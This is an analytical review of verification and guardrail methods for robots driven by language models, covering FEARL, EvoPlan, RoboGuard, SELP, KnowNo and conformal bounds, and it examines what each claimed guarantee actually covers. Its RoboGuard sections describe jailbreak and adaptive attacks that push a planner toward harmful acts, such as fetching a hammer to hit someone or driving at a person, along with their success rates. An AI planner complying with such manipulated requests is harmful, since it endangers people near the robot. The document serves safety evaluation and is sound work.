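Existing tools can't verify a neural network as large as a language model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gets around this by dividing the robot's controller in two. In its system, FEARL, a large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, the safety module, uses this list and readings from simple sensors to choose the action.

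For indoor navigation, a laser scanner measures the distance in 11 directions, and the robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. One of five rules forbids going forward when the three middle readings are 0.2 m or less. A verification program looks for regions of the module's inputs where the module never chooses a forbidden action, whatever numbers the large model sends. So if the large model hallucinates an empty room, the module still won't drive the robot toward a wall 20 cm away.

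The program certified 78.9% of the input space for the main indoor version. In the rest, a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces forbidden ones. The certified region comes from sampling, so it can contain errors. With 99.99% confidence, the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of it.

That 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, and the robot may meet some inputs far more often than others. To bound how often it breaks a rule while driving, Corsi and colleagues multiply the 0.5% by the certified share and by the peak density of the robot's visits across the input space, but they give no figure for this density. If a robot spent all its time in a thousandth of the space, the peak density would be at least 1,000 and the bound on the violation rate would exceed 390%, which rules nothing out because a rate can't exceed 100%. With 11 distances and 12 other numbers as inputs,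 a real robot probably visits much less than a thousandth of the space.

The proof also concerns the module's choice of action, so in this respect it is closer to a satisfied formula than to a reachable set. Whether the robot avoids the obstacle depends on the rules and the sensor:

- The robot has no "stop" action. If obstacles trigger the rules on both its left and its right, all three actions are forbidden.
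- On the physical robot, the software averages the last three to five scans, taken about ten times a second. If someone steps to within 15 cm of the scanner, the average after four of five scans is still 0.72 m, because the oldest scan shows 3 m of free space. The rule applies only at the fifth scan, 0.4 s after the first. At the simulated top speed of 0.25 m/s, the robot would cover 10 of the 15 cm by then.
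- The software treats a missing reading as 3 m of free space. A glass door that returns no signal would look like an empty room.

In simulated indoor and outdoor navigation, 1.3% to 2.7% of runs involved a violation without the shield, and none did with it. Corsi and colleagues then tested a version on a Stretch 2, a wheeled household robot, in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 m. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal equally often in both cases, so the shield didn't prevent collisions by keeping the robot from its task. This is good evidence for the shield, though it is experimental evidence rather than a proof.

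### What EvoPlan's "guarantees" cover

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) promises "Spatio-Temporal Guarantees" in its subtitle and explains two guarantees in its abstract. The first is that the plan is valid, meaning that every action's preconditions hold and the plan reaches its goal. The second is that the motion satisfies a signal temporal logic formula that the software learned from data.

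For robots moving among pedestrians, the data are recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The software searches for a formula that accepts these recordings and rejects altered versions in which, for example, the robot speeds or crowds someone. The resulting formula has 17 clauses that must always hold. They require, among other things, a speed of at most 2.603 m/s, a clearance of at least 0.483 m, and a time to collision of at least 0.452 s.

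These numbers describe how the operators drove and were not derived from the robot's braking ability. Suppose a person steps out 1.2 m in front of a robot moving at 2.6 m/s. The time to collision is 0.46 s, so the robot still satisfies these clauses. But with the brakes and 0.1 s delay from the earlier example, it needs 1.95 m to stop. A barrier function would have to exclude this state, because no command can keep the robot within the rules. When Nukapotula and colleagues tested the formula on 1,696 contacts between a simulated robot and people, it flagged only 51.8% of them.

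EvoPlan checks the planned waypoints against the formula before the robot moves, and checks the measured motion during the run. The second check doesn't depend on the robot following its plan. But it detects a clearance violation only after it has happened, so the software can only react.

In five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot had one collision, when a dense group left it no acceptable new route in time. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

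Nukapotula and colleagues disclose that a simpler monitor with a 1 m limit, not the learned formula, triggered the new routes on a physical Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. The four runs in which a person stepped into the robot's path are therefore poor evidence for the guarantee in the subtitle. The smallest clearance in each run was between 2.5 and 33 cm by the monitor's measurements, less than the 48.3 cm that the learned formula requires at all times. The closest approach ended without contact. The robot was not necessarily at fault for the shortfall, since a person can always step inside its margin.

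### Harm without a collision

A motion guarantee means that the protected parts of the robot won't touch the obstacles in the model, as long as speeds, delays and position errors stay within the stated bounds. A check on an action list can't guarantee this. For a robot that mostly drives around a building, avoiding these collisions is much of physical safety.

A guarantee about motion doesn't help if the task itself is harmful. A robot could bring a child a cup of drain cleaner without coming near an obstacle. Corsi and colleagues exclude hazards that the robot has to recognise from a camera image, such as a glass too close to the edge of a table. Nukapotula and colleagues write that their constraint applies "after a task is judged appropriate", so something else has to make that judgement.

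Some researchers try to connect the two. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes defences that combine fast barrier filters with slower checks, in which a language model translates safety rules into temporal logic. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites a barrier filter for "semantic safety constraints", which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. Such a filter can keep a robot out of a region chosen based on what the objects are, but the barrier theorem still applies if the software has chosen the wrong region.

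Some useful tasks also require contact. A robot that helps someone into a coat has to touch them, so its safety depends on how hard it pushes. Agarwal limits the filter to objects that the robot should not touch.

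## Safety rates: measured results reported beside guarantees

A guarantee about a robot's motion doesn't cover whether the robot should be doing the task at all. RoboGuard, a safety system for robots directed by language models, uses a second language model to make that judgement. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) prove that RoboGuard will "always provide a safe control plan". They also report that unsafe plans got through 2.3% of the time in one set of attacks.

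These results are compatible because "safe" means something different in each. In the theorem, a plan is safe if it satisfies the formulas that the second model wrote. In the experiments, a plan is unsafe if the robot complies with a harmful request. If the formulas are wrong, a plan can meet the theorem's definition of safe even though the robot is complying with a harmful request.

### Where RoboGuard fails

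Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a few general rules in English. In the main experiments the rules were to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of the regions, objects and people it detects. GPT-4o uses the rules and the map to write LTL formulas for that place, such as G ¬goto(region_1). It doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it.

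The planner receives the instructions and proposes a plan. Software uses an automaton to check the whole plan against the formulas. If the plan fails, the software rejects it and keeps only the safety specification. The theorem guarantees a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes.

Suppose a user has tricked the planner into looking for something to hit a person with, and a hammer is in the next room. If GPT-4o recognises the hammer as a possible weapon, the specification forbids the robot to approach it, and the software rejects the plan. If GPT-4o treats the hammer as an ordinary tool, the plan satisfies the specification and the robot goes to fetch it. The theorem holds in both cases, but the second counts as a failure in the experiment. Ravichandran and colleagues give the hammer as an example of what RoboGuard had to recognise, and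 attribute the failures to missing or unsuitable formulas.

They also ran an experiment that supports this diagnosis. GPT-4o normally reasons step by step before it writes each formula. They removed this reasoning, and separately raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the model's output more random. They attacked each version in simulations of an office building:

| How GPT-4o writes the formulas | Attacks that succeeded |
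|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
| With reasoning, higher temperature | 4.3% |
| Without reasoning | 12.8% |
| Without reasoning, higher temperature | 25.7% |

All four versions used the same software to enforce the formulas, and the same theorem applied to each. The claim that RoboGuard "always" provides a safe plan therefore applies equally to the version that fails 4% of the time and the one that fails 26%.

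The theorem was a remark in the first version of the paper, from March 2025. The version that *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted in February 2026 states it as a theorem and adds a short proof. The proof mistakenly treats the formulas as "co-safe", which means that some finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy them for good. "Never go to region 1" is not co-safe, because the robot could always go there later. The conclusion still holds for a plan that ends, since "never" then means "at no step of this plan", provided that the formulas don't contradict each other. If GPT-4o wrote that the robot must eventually enter a corridor and must never enter it, no plan could satisfy both.

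Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formulas match the designer's idea of safety, and they list an accurate map as a requirement. In one physical test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained nobody, so GPT-4o wrote no formula about people, and RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected a person, GPT-4o wrote a formula and RoboGuard stopped the robot from driving at the person. If the camera had missed the person, there would have been no formula against the collision.

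### Which attacks the abstract covers

For the simulated tests, Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone. They tried these 70 requests in three kinds of environment, for a total of 210 trials for each type of attack. In some attacks the attacker prepared the wording without any access to RoboGuard, while in others the attacker adapted it after seeing how RoboGuard responded.

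| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack that sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, and sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, and sees the formulas but not the map | – | 3.8% |
| The same, and sees both | – | 5.2% |

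*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026) reports in its abstract that RoboGuard reduces the execution of unsafe plans "from over 92% to below 3%" in experiments with "worst-case jailbreaking attacks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety training. Both figures are for the automated attack prepared in advance. Two of the four adaptive attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time. The abstract of the paper's first version claimed "below 2.5%", and the introduction of the published version still gives that figure, but all four adaptive attacks succeeded at least 2.5% of the time. The project page also gives the figure as under 3%, "even in adversarial settings".

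"Worst-case" should refer to the worst case tested, which gives 5.2%. A reduction from 92% to 5% would still be impressive, and the adaptive results are in the same table. The most successful attacker also had access that an ordinary user would probably lack.

The 5.2% rate corresponds to 11 successes in 210 trials, and the 2.3% rate to about 5. If the trials were independent, the usual 95% intervals would run from roughly 3% to 9% for the first rate and from 1% to 5.5% for the second. The data are therefore consistent with adaptation helping the attacker a lot or hardly at all. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the increase as marginal.

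The lowest rate in the table, 0.2%, is harder to interpret. It can't be a share of 210 trials, because one success would be 0.48%. The 0.1% reported in the first version can't be either. Ravichandran and colleagues also write that the planner refused 98.75% of the plain requests, but 98.75% of 210 is 207.4, which isn't a whole number. The published table gives means with standard deviations, so perhaps they repeated the trials or averaged over groups of different sizes. The rate was evidently low, but a reader can't work out how many failures it represents.

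### How to read a zero

Ravichandran and colleagues then tested RoboGuard on a physical Jackal, using five versions of each of the seven harmful requests. The automated attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. They summarise this as preventing 100% of the attacks.

A system that sometimes fails can easily get through 35 trials without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)³⁵. This comes to 49% if *p* is 2%, 17% if *p* is 5%, and 2.5% if *p* is 10%. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability falls to 5%:

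(1 − *p*)³⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082

If RoboGuard's true failure rate were above 8.2%, a run of 35 trials with no failures would happen less than once in 20 attempts. The true rate could therefore be as high as 8.2%, but this is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often RoboGuard fails. For larger numbers of trials with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives about 1.4% for 210 trials.

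The physical result looks better than the 2.3% failure rate in simulation, but the difference could be due to chance, since a system with a true failure rate of 2.3% would get through 35 trials without a failure 44% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder scenarios they could create in simulation, which may be right.

The bound of 8.2% relies on two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent, which is doubtful because each request was tried in five wordings. If GPT-4o protects an emergency exit under one wording, it will probably do so under all five. If the wording makes no difference at all, there are only seven separate trials, and the bound rises to 35%.

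The other assumption is that the trials represent the situations in which someone wants to know the failure rate. Most people will never run an automated attack on their robot. In the physical tests, the planner refused every plain harmful request even without RoboGuard, so the zero in that row of the results doesn't show whether RoboGuard helps. But a robot in a cluttered workshop may meet objects harder to judge than those in the tests. The bound is also a rate per attack, whereas safety standards for machinery often limit dangerous failures per hour of operation.

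The same calculation applies to claims about usefulness. Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard prevented the attacks "without compromising on utility", since the physical robot also completed all ten harmless tasks. With only ten trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmless tasks that RoboGuard might spoil is 26%. The robot also completed every harmless task in simulation, which provides some further support.

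### What counts as a safe run

A safety rate also depends on what researchers do with runs in which the robot achieves nothing. Suppose a robot attempts the book task ten times under the coffee rule:

- In six runs, it turns on the machine and then delivers the book.
- In one run, it delivers the book without turning on the machine.
- In three runs, the planner produces no plan and the robot stays in its dock.

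Yang and colleagues count every run without a violation as safe, so nine of the ten runs qualify and the safety rate is 90%. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, accepted for the ICRA 2025 robotics conference) counts only the runs in which the robot both finishes the task and obeys the rules, so the safety rate is 60%. If the robot stayed in its dock all ten times, the first definition would give 100% and the second 0%.

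*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), which concerns plans for household robots, uses a third measure, the share of final plans that contain an unsafe action. If runs without a plan don't count, one of the seven plans is unsafe, or 14%. The paper reports separately how often the robot reaches its goal and how often it refuses a harmless task. This is a good solution because it shows whether a low rate of unsafe actions comes from the robot doing little.

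Wu and colleagues' SELP translates a user's command into linear temporal logic (LTL) and then restricts what the language model can write. For each command, it produces 20 rewordings and ten formulas for each rewording, groups logically equivalent formulas, and picks the largest group. While the model writes the plan, SELP applies the same test as the Safety Chip's monitor, but it sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero instead of explaining the error, so the model has to choose another action. Wu and colleagues also trained the model on efficient plans.

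They compared SELP with the Safety Chip and with a brute-force search for a plan that satisfies the formula. In one set of tasks, a drone had to visit the rooms of a building under rules such as "Don't visit the black room before the orange room". A method that ran out of time, usually after 300 seconds, failed on both safety and completion. The last column below applies the "no violation" definition to the same results:

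| Method, drone tasks | Tasks completed, with or without violations | Safety rate in Wu and colleagues | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELP | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Safety Chip | 91.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% to 92.6% |
| Brute-force search | 84.6% | 84.6% | 100% |

The search never produced a plan that broke a rule, but it produced no plan for 15.4% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues count those tasks as unsafe, which makes SELP safer by more than ten percentage points. By the other definition, which counts only broken rules, the search is perfect and SELP fails in 4.8% of runs. SELP may well be the better choice for a drone that has to inspect a building, because a robot that does nothing isn't much use. But if a broken rule could injure someone, the 4.8% is more important than the time saved.

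The Safety Chip's 84.4% is also hard to compare with the 100% that Yang and colleagues report. Wu and colleagues used longer tasks and counted unfinished ones as unsafe. The 100% also depended on an expert checking the Safety Chip's formulas, and Wu and colleagues don't describe any such check.

Wu and colleagues, like Ravichandran and colleagues, claim enforcement and also report a measured rate. They write in the abstract that restricting the model's output works by "ensuring the generated plans conform to the LTL". Wrong formulas can explain some of the 4.8% violation rate, but probably less than half of it, because SELP chose the correct formula for 98.0% of drone commands. Another possible cause is that the software only removes actions that make success impossible. This keeps an accepting state within reach but doesn't force the plan to get there before it ends.

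Papers also differ in what they count as a violation. *SAGE* (2026) presents a check on household plans as a "safety layer", but it uses "unsafe", as SafeInferCom does, for a step whose preconditions don't hold. For the simplest planner, the check raised the share of steps that succeeded in a simulator by about 11 percentage points.

The meaning of "safe" can change with the rules, even within one system. In a further test of RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues imagined a robot that looks for victims after a disaster. They dropped the privacy rule, because the robot's job is to find people, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. A robot that quietly observed an injured person would violate the original rules but satisfy the new ones.

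### Zero violations and "provably safe"

Papers on software agents provide two recent examples of a perfect compliance record alongside a much lower success rate. *Soteria*, which combines plan checking with a monitor, reports full conformance and no violations on a set of airline customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 60% of the tasks with one language model and 62% with another. These percentages would be its safety rates under Wu and colleagues' definition.

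The tests also separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the monitor. Checking plans in advance reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with the first model and from 27 to 24 with the second. After another change that split long plans into shorter ones, adding the monitor to the checked plans reduced violations to zero.

The second example, Nguyen's *VerAct*, has "Provably Safe" in its title and is listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It describes an agent in which a language model proposes actions and a separate symbolic program verifies them. Nguyen found that asking language models to verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they got the order of events wrong or made arithmetic errors. With the separate program, the agent succeeded in 80.1% of 28,080 episodes and violated no constraints in any of them.

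The abstract's only support for "provably" is this count, and it does not mention a proof. A proof of the usual kind would be plausible for such a program, but it would have to rest on the program's design, since no number of clean episodes proves that the next one will be clean.

The result is strong as a measurement. If the episodes were independent and representative, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 1 in 9,400. However, about 5,600 of the episodes counted as having zero violations ended without success. If the same program both blocks violations and defines them, a count of zero is close to what its design already predicts, like the Safety Chip's 100%. Nguyen's examples of harm include an agent that exceeds a medication limit, and the count would stay at zero even if someone had entered the wrong limit.

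## "Statistical guarantees": coverage bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a lower bound on coverage, the probability that a set of predicted options for the next case contains the correct one. A measured safety rate, by contrast, describes runs that have already happened. Researchers who apply conformal prediction to language-model planners call the coverage bound a statistical guarantee. Their robots usually ask a person for help when the set contains more than one option.

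The proof is short and holds however bad the language model is. But it only bounds how often a set of options includes the right one, on average over all kinds of task. Concluding that a robot will do the right thing requires several more assumptions.

### How to calibrate a planner

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They believe it was the first system to use conformal prediction for language-based planning. In their opening example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, which could damage the microwave or start a fire.

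The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability. In the example, it gives 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.41 to microwaving the metal bowl, and 0.08 and 0.03 to two steps that involve the waste bins.

Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so these numbers mean little by themselves. Calibration gives them a meaning:

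1. Researchers collect *n* scenarios and mark the correct option in each.
2. For each scenario, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Here ε is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
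4. In each new case, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. These options form the prediction set.

Suppose the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10 in nine calibration scenarios. If ε is 0.2, the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.65 (1 − 0.35), so the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. Both bowls pass, and the robot asks which one to use. The cut-off in Ren and colleagues' example was 0.21, and the robot asks the same question.

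The theorem is

P(correct option in set) ≥ 1 − ε

The new case also has a score, although nobody knows it until someone marks the correct option. The set contains the correct option exactly when this score is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine. Suppose the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the joint ranking, so the probability that it is among the first eight, and that the set therefore contains the correct option, is 8/10.

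Without exchangeability, the last step fails. If the nine scenarios come from a tidy kitchen and the new one comes from a workshop full of tools that the model confuses, the new score will probably land near the top of the ranking, and the 80% bound no longer follows.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, because a bad model leads to a lower cut-off and larger sets. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A planner that put all five options in every set would have 100% coverage but ask for help every time. Papers should therefore report the help rate alongside coverage, just as they should report the completion rate alongside the safety rate.

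### From coverage to a completed task

In their abstract, Ren and colleagues promise "statistical guarantees on task completion". They derive this guarantee from coverage. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out, and if it also contains others, a person picks the correct one. The robot can therefore fail only when the correct option is missing, which happens with probability at most ε.

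This argument assumes that the person always answers correctly, and Ren and colleagues say they don't consider human error. When several options are acceptable, the person also has to choose the one the model gave the highest probability, so the software lists the options from most to least probable.

The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot's skills work. Ren and colleagues call these assumptions the main limitation of their work.

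If each step of a five-step task had 85% coverage and the steps were independent, all five sets would contain the correct option only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and give each task the score of its worst step. Every set in a new task then contains the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε. *CoFineLLM*, a language-model planner from 2025, uses the same kind of score. The calibration assumes that the robot completed all earlier steps correctly, so one wrong answer from the person can put the robot in a situation that the calibration doesn't cover.

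Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 scenarios for each setting and tested KnowNo on three kinds of physical robot:

| Robot and task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that sorts toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | In 92% of trials, at 58% of steps |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Two arms that move or hand over objects | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 trials | In 92% of cases, and in 9 of the 10 trials |

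In the kitchen, the share of correct plans met the target, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks. About one correct plan in eight failed when the robot carried it out. The theorem assumes that the skills work, so these failures don't contradict it. But it is worded as a bound on the "task completion rate", and someone who read only that phrase would expect the robot to complete at least 85% of its tasks.

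Ren and colleagues write that the robot reached its target success rate "precisely" on the toy food tasks. It completed 37 of 50 (74%), which is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 84%, so the close match is partly luck.

The results show that asking for help works. Without it, the arm had a correct plan in 41% of trials and the kitchen robot in 62%. KnowNo was also better at choosing when to ask than a simpler rule that adds up the model's probabilities until they pass a limit. The two methods were equally successful in the toy-food task, but the simpler rule asked for help at 72% of steps, more often than KnowNo.

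The robot asks for help more often when instructions are vaguer. In simulations with a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an odd name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 79% when it left a number unspecified, as in "a few blocks".

The most worrying failure is a set whose only option is wrong, because the robot then acts without asking. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were two sodas and two drawers. The set contained only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it", which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the top one without asking. The same failure with the two bowls could lead the robot to put the metal one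 in the microwave.

### What 85% means for one robot

The probability in the theorem is an average over calibration sets as well as new tasks. But someone who buys a robot gets one calibration, and the probability for that calibration may be higher or lower than the average.

With *n* = 400 and ε = 0.15, the cut-off comes from the 341st smallest score. If no two scores are equal, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta(341, 60) distribution, with a mean of 341/401, or about 0.85, and a standard deviation of about 0.018. Most calibrations would give coverage between 81% and 89%, and about one in a hundred would give less than 81%.

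Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating with a smaller ε, so that coverage reaches the target with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set. For a target of 85% and 400 scenarios, they calibrate for about 89%. This is a good solution, and it requires the robot to ask the user only a few more questions.

The target success rate can still allow many failures. A robot that does 200 tasks a day and succeeds at 95% of them fails ten times a day on average. At 85%, it fails 30 times. Those failures may be acceptable if the robot is putting drinks in the wrong drawer, but not if it is putting metal in a microwave. The bound counts either mistake as one error, but safety engineers define risk as also depending on the severity of the harm.

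### A good average with a dangerous gap

The bound applies to all tasks together, so good results on common tasks can make up for bad results on rare, dangerous ones. Suppose that a robot does 1,000 tasks, and a mistake in 100 of them could hurt someone:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Correct option in set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Dangerous if done wrong | 100 | 40 | 40% |
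| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

An 85% guarantee holds here even though most of the sets in the dangerous group omit the correct option. This can happen because the software uses the same cut-off for every task. If the language model is confidently wrong about which objects can go on a stove, it may give the correct option a probability of 0.05 in all such cases. The correct option then falls below the cut-off, but the ordinary tasks keep average coverage at or above 85%.

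Ren and colleagues drew the instructions for their kitchen tests from seven types with equal probability. One type was "unsafe", such as "Place the bowl on the stove, please." The 85% guarantee would hold even if the robot failed on every unsafe instruction and succeeded on all the others, because one seventh is 14.3%, which is less than the permitted 15% failure rate. There is no sign that this happened, but Ren and colleagues report a single success rate for all seven types, so a reader can't check.

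One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which gives a bound for each group by the same proof but requires more data. Dividing 400 scenarios among seven types leaves about 57 for each, and the standard deviation of the coverage within a type rises to about 4.5 percentage points. A 99% target requires at least 99 scenarios per group to give a usable cut-off.

The software also has to recognise which group a new instruction belongs to before the robot acts. Somebody has to think of the dangerous group in advance, which is hard for accidents nobody has seen yet.

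### Bounds on missions, plans and formulas

Yiannis Kantaros of Washington University in St Louis co-authored three papers that apply conformal prediction to longer plans or to temporal logic. Each paper bounds the probability of a different event.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, present a planner called HERACLEs. The user writes a mission as an LTL formula, but its propositions are sub-tasks in ordinary language. In one example, the robot has to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered a drink or an apple:

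F pen ∧ (¬pen U (drink ∨ apple))

Here "pen" is true when the robot has delivered the pen, and the others work the same way. A conventional planner picks the next sub-task, and a language model chooses the actions for it. If the prediction set contains several actions, the software requests a different sub-task from the planner. In the example, the set contains several places to go for the drink, so the robot delivers the apple instead. The robot asks a person for help only if no other sub-task is available.

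The guarantee bounds the probability that the robot completes the mission, meaning that its actions satisfy the formula. Wang, Tong and colleagues assume that the robot's skills never fail. They also leave out the "always" operator for simplicity, so that a robot can satisfy every formula in finite time. Their formulas can delay an action until something else has happened, but they can't express a lasting ban such as G ¬is_grabbed(knife), which is the usual form of a safety rule in this field.

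*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner for robot teams with "Safe" in its full name. The paper bounds the probability that the set of possible plans contains the correct plan for the whole team. The robots choose their actions one after another, and each choice has its own prediction set. If a set contains several actions, the robots can try again in a different order before asking a person.

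To be correct, a plan may have to avoid a danger. In one mission, three robots must deliver food, and Robot 1 must never pick up a knife. But each mission has at most one such requirement alongside its deliveries, and a plan that violates it counts the same as one that fails to deliver the food.

In simulated homes, the team had the correct plan in 94.59% of missions when the target was 90%, and in 96.57% when it was 95%. With GPT-3.5, the robots needed help with 4.4% and 8.1% of their decisions, respectively. With Llama 2-7b, a smaller model, these rates rose to 25% and 40%. Because every robot makes a decision at every step, a team of 15 that needed help with 8.1% of decisions would ask more than one question per step on average.

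Wang and colleagues drew a new set of 30 calibration missions for every test mission, as the averaged form of the theorem requires. A real team would more likely calibrate once. With 30 missions and a target of 95%, the cut-off depends entirely on the mission with the highest score. A single calibration has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of giving less than 95% coverage. Wang and colleagues mention a stronger guarantee for a fixed calibration set but don't use it in these tests.

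They state in their abstract that the planner can achieve the chosen success rate "assuming successful plan execution", an important condition that the KnowNo abstract leaves out.

### A bound on the translation into LTL

The Safety Chip needs an expert because a language model sometimes translates a rule into the wrong formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify this risk by bounding the probability that the formula is equivalent to the instruction, meaning that a plan satisfies the formula if and only if it carries out the instruction. An accurate translation of a dangerous instruction would therefore count as a success.

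The software builds the formula one symbol or proposition at a time. At each step, it asks GPT-4o the same question ten times and uses each answer's share of the ten responses as its probability. If the prediction set contains several answers, the software asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers in both models' sets. If several remain, a person chooses.

A typical mistake is a misplaced bracket. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula of the form

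F (monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

This requires the robot to be at the monument from the beginning. The correct formula puts the "always" inside the bracket, so that it applies only once the robot has arrived:

F (monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3)

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated with 200 delivery and transport instructions. They then tested the system on instructions of the same kind, and on new kinds of task such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring a building:

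| Target | Correct, same kind | Formulas that needed a person | Correct, new kinds | Formulas that needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The method does well on familiar instructions. When GPT-4o simply used its most frequent answer at each step, it translated 87.4% of a similar set correctly, so the method improves accuracy substantially while taking very little of the user's time. Chance could explain the rates slightly below target in tests of this size.

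The bound also depends on whose reading of an instruction counts as correct. One test instruction tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery straight away or that it must reach street 4 first. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the more permissive reading and counted the other as an error. They point out that if a user reads such sentences differently, the user's data would differ from the calibration data, and the guarantee might no longer hold.

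### When the robot's work changes

The right-hand side of the table shows results without exchangeability. With a target of 99%, the error rate rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of formulas that needed a person rose only from 4% to 6%. The robot mostly responded to unfamiliar work by making mistakes without asking for help, because the correct answer was missing from the prediction sets, so the user would have little warning that the guarantee had stopped applying.

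Sundarsingh and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold in these tests, though they consider the results reasonable for such a severe shift. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest remedying this with robust conformal prediction, which keeps the bound valid for every distribution of tasks within a chosen distance of the calibration data. This method usually produces larger prediction sets, so the robot asks more questions. Someone also has to choose the distance before knowing how much the robot's tasks will differ from the calibration data.

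In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) write that the usual guarantees "collapse" once the surroundings differ from those in the training data. To address this in motion planning, they combine robust conformal prediction with a diffusion model, which generates artificial data, and allow for differences between the generated data and the real distribution. They report safe behaviour under several kinds of shift in a simulator. They don't test language-model planners, so it remains open whether the method would help a robot that receives a new kind of instruction.

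The guarantee can also fail when the language model changes but the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing either one after calibration can alter the scores enough to break the bound, and tests that keep the same settings throughout substantially overstate how reliable the system will be in use.

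These experiments don't involve robots, but the proof is the same. If a company calibrated its planner on a large server and then compressed the model to fit on the robot's own computer, it would have to calibrate again before claiming the same coverage, even if the kitchen, the instructions and the cut-off were unchanged.

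## How press offices, journalists and summary sites report the claims

Few people outside robotics read proofs about prediction sets or automata. The rest are more likely to hear about the results from a university press office, a trade magazine or a website that summarises papers. The writers there decide which of a proof's conditions to mention. If they drop the conditions and keep the word "safe", readers may mistake a theorem about a model for a promise about a real robot.

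### KnowNo and the surgical robot

KnowNo, the planner from Ren and colleagues, asks a person for help when its prediction set contains more than one option. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?*, a news story from May 2024, describes this as key to making robots "safer and more efficient". The story explains that a user can set "a target degree of success", for example by allowing a surgical robot far fewer errors than one that tidies a living room.

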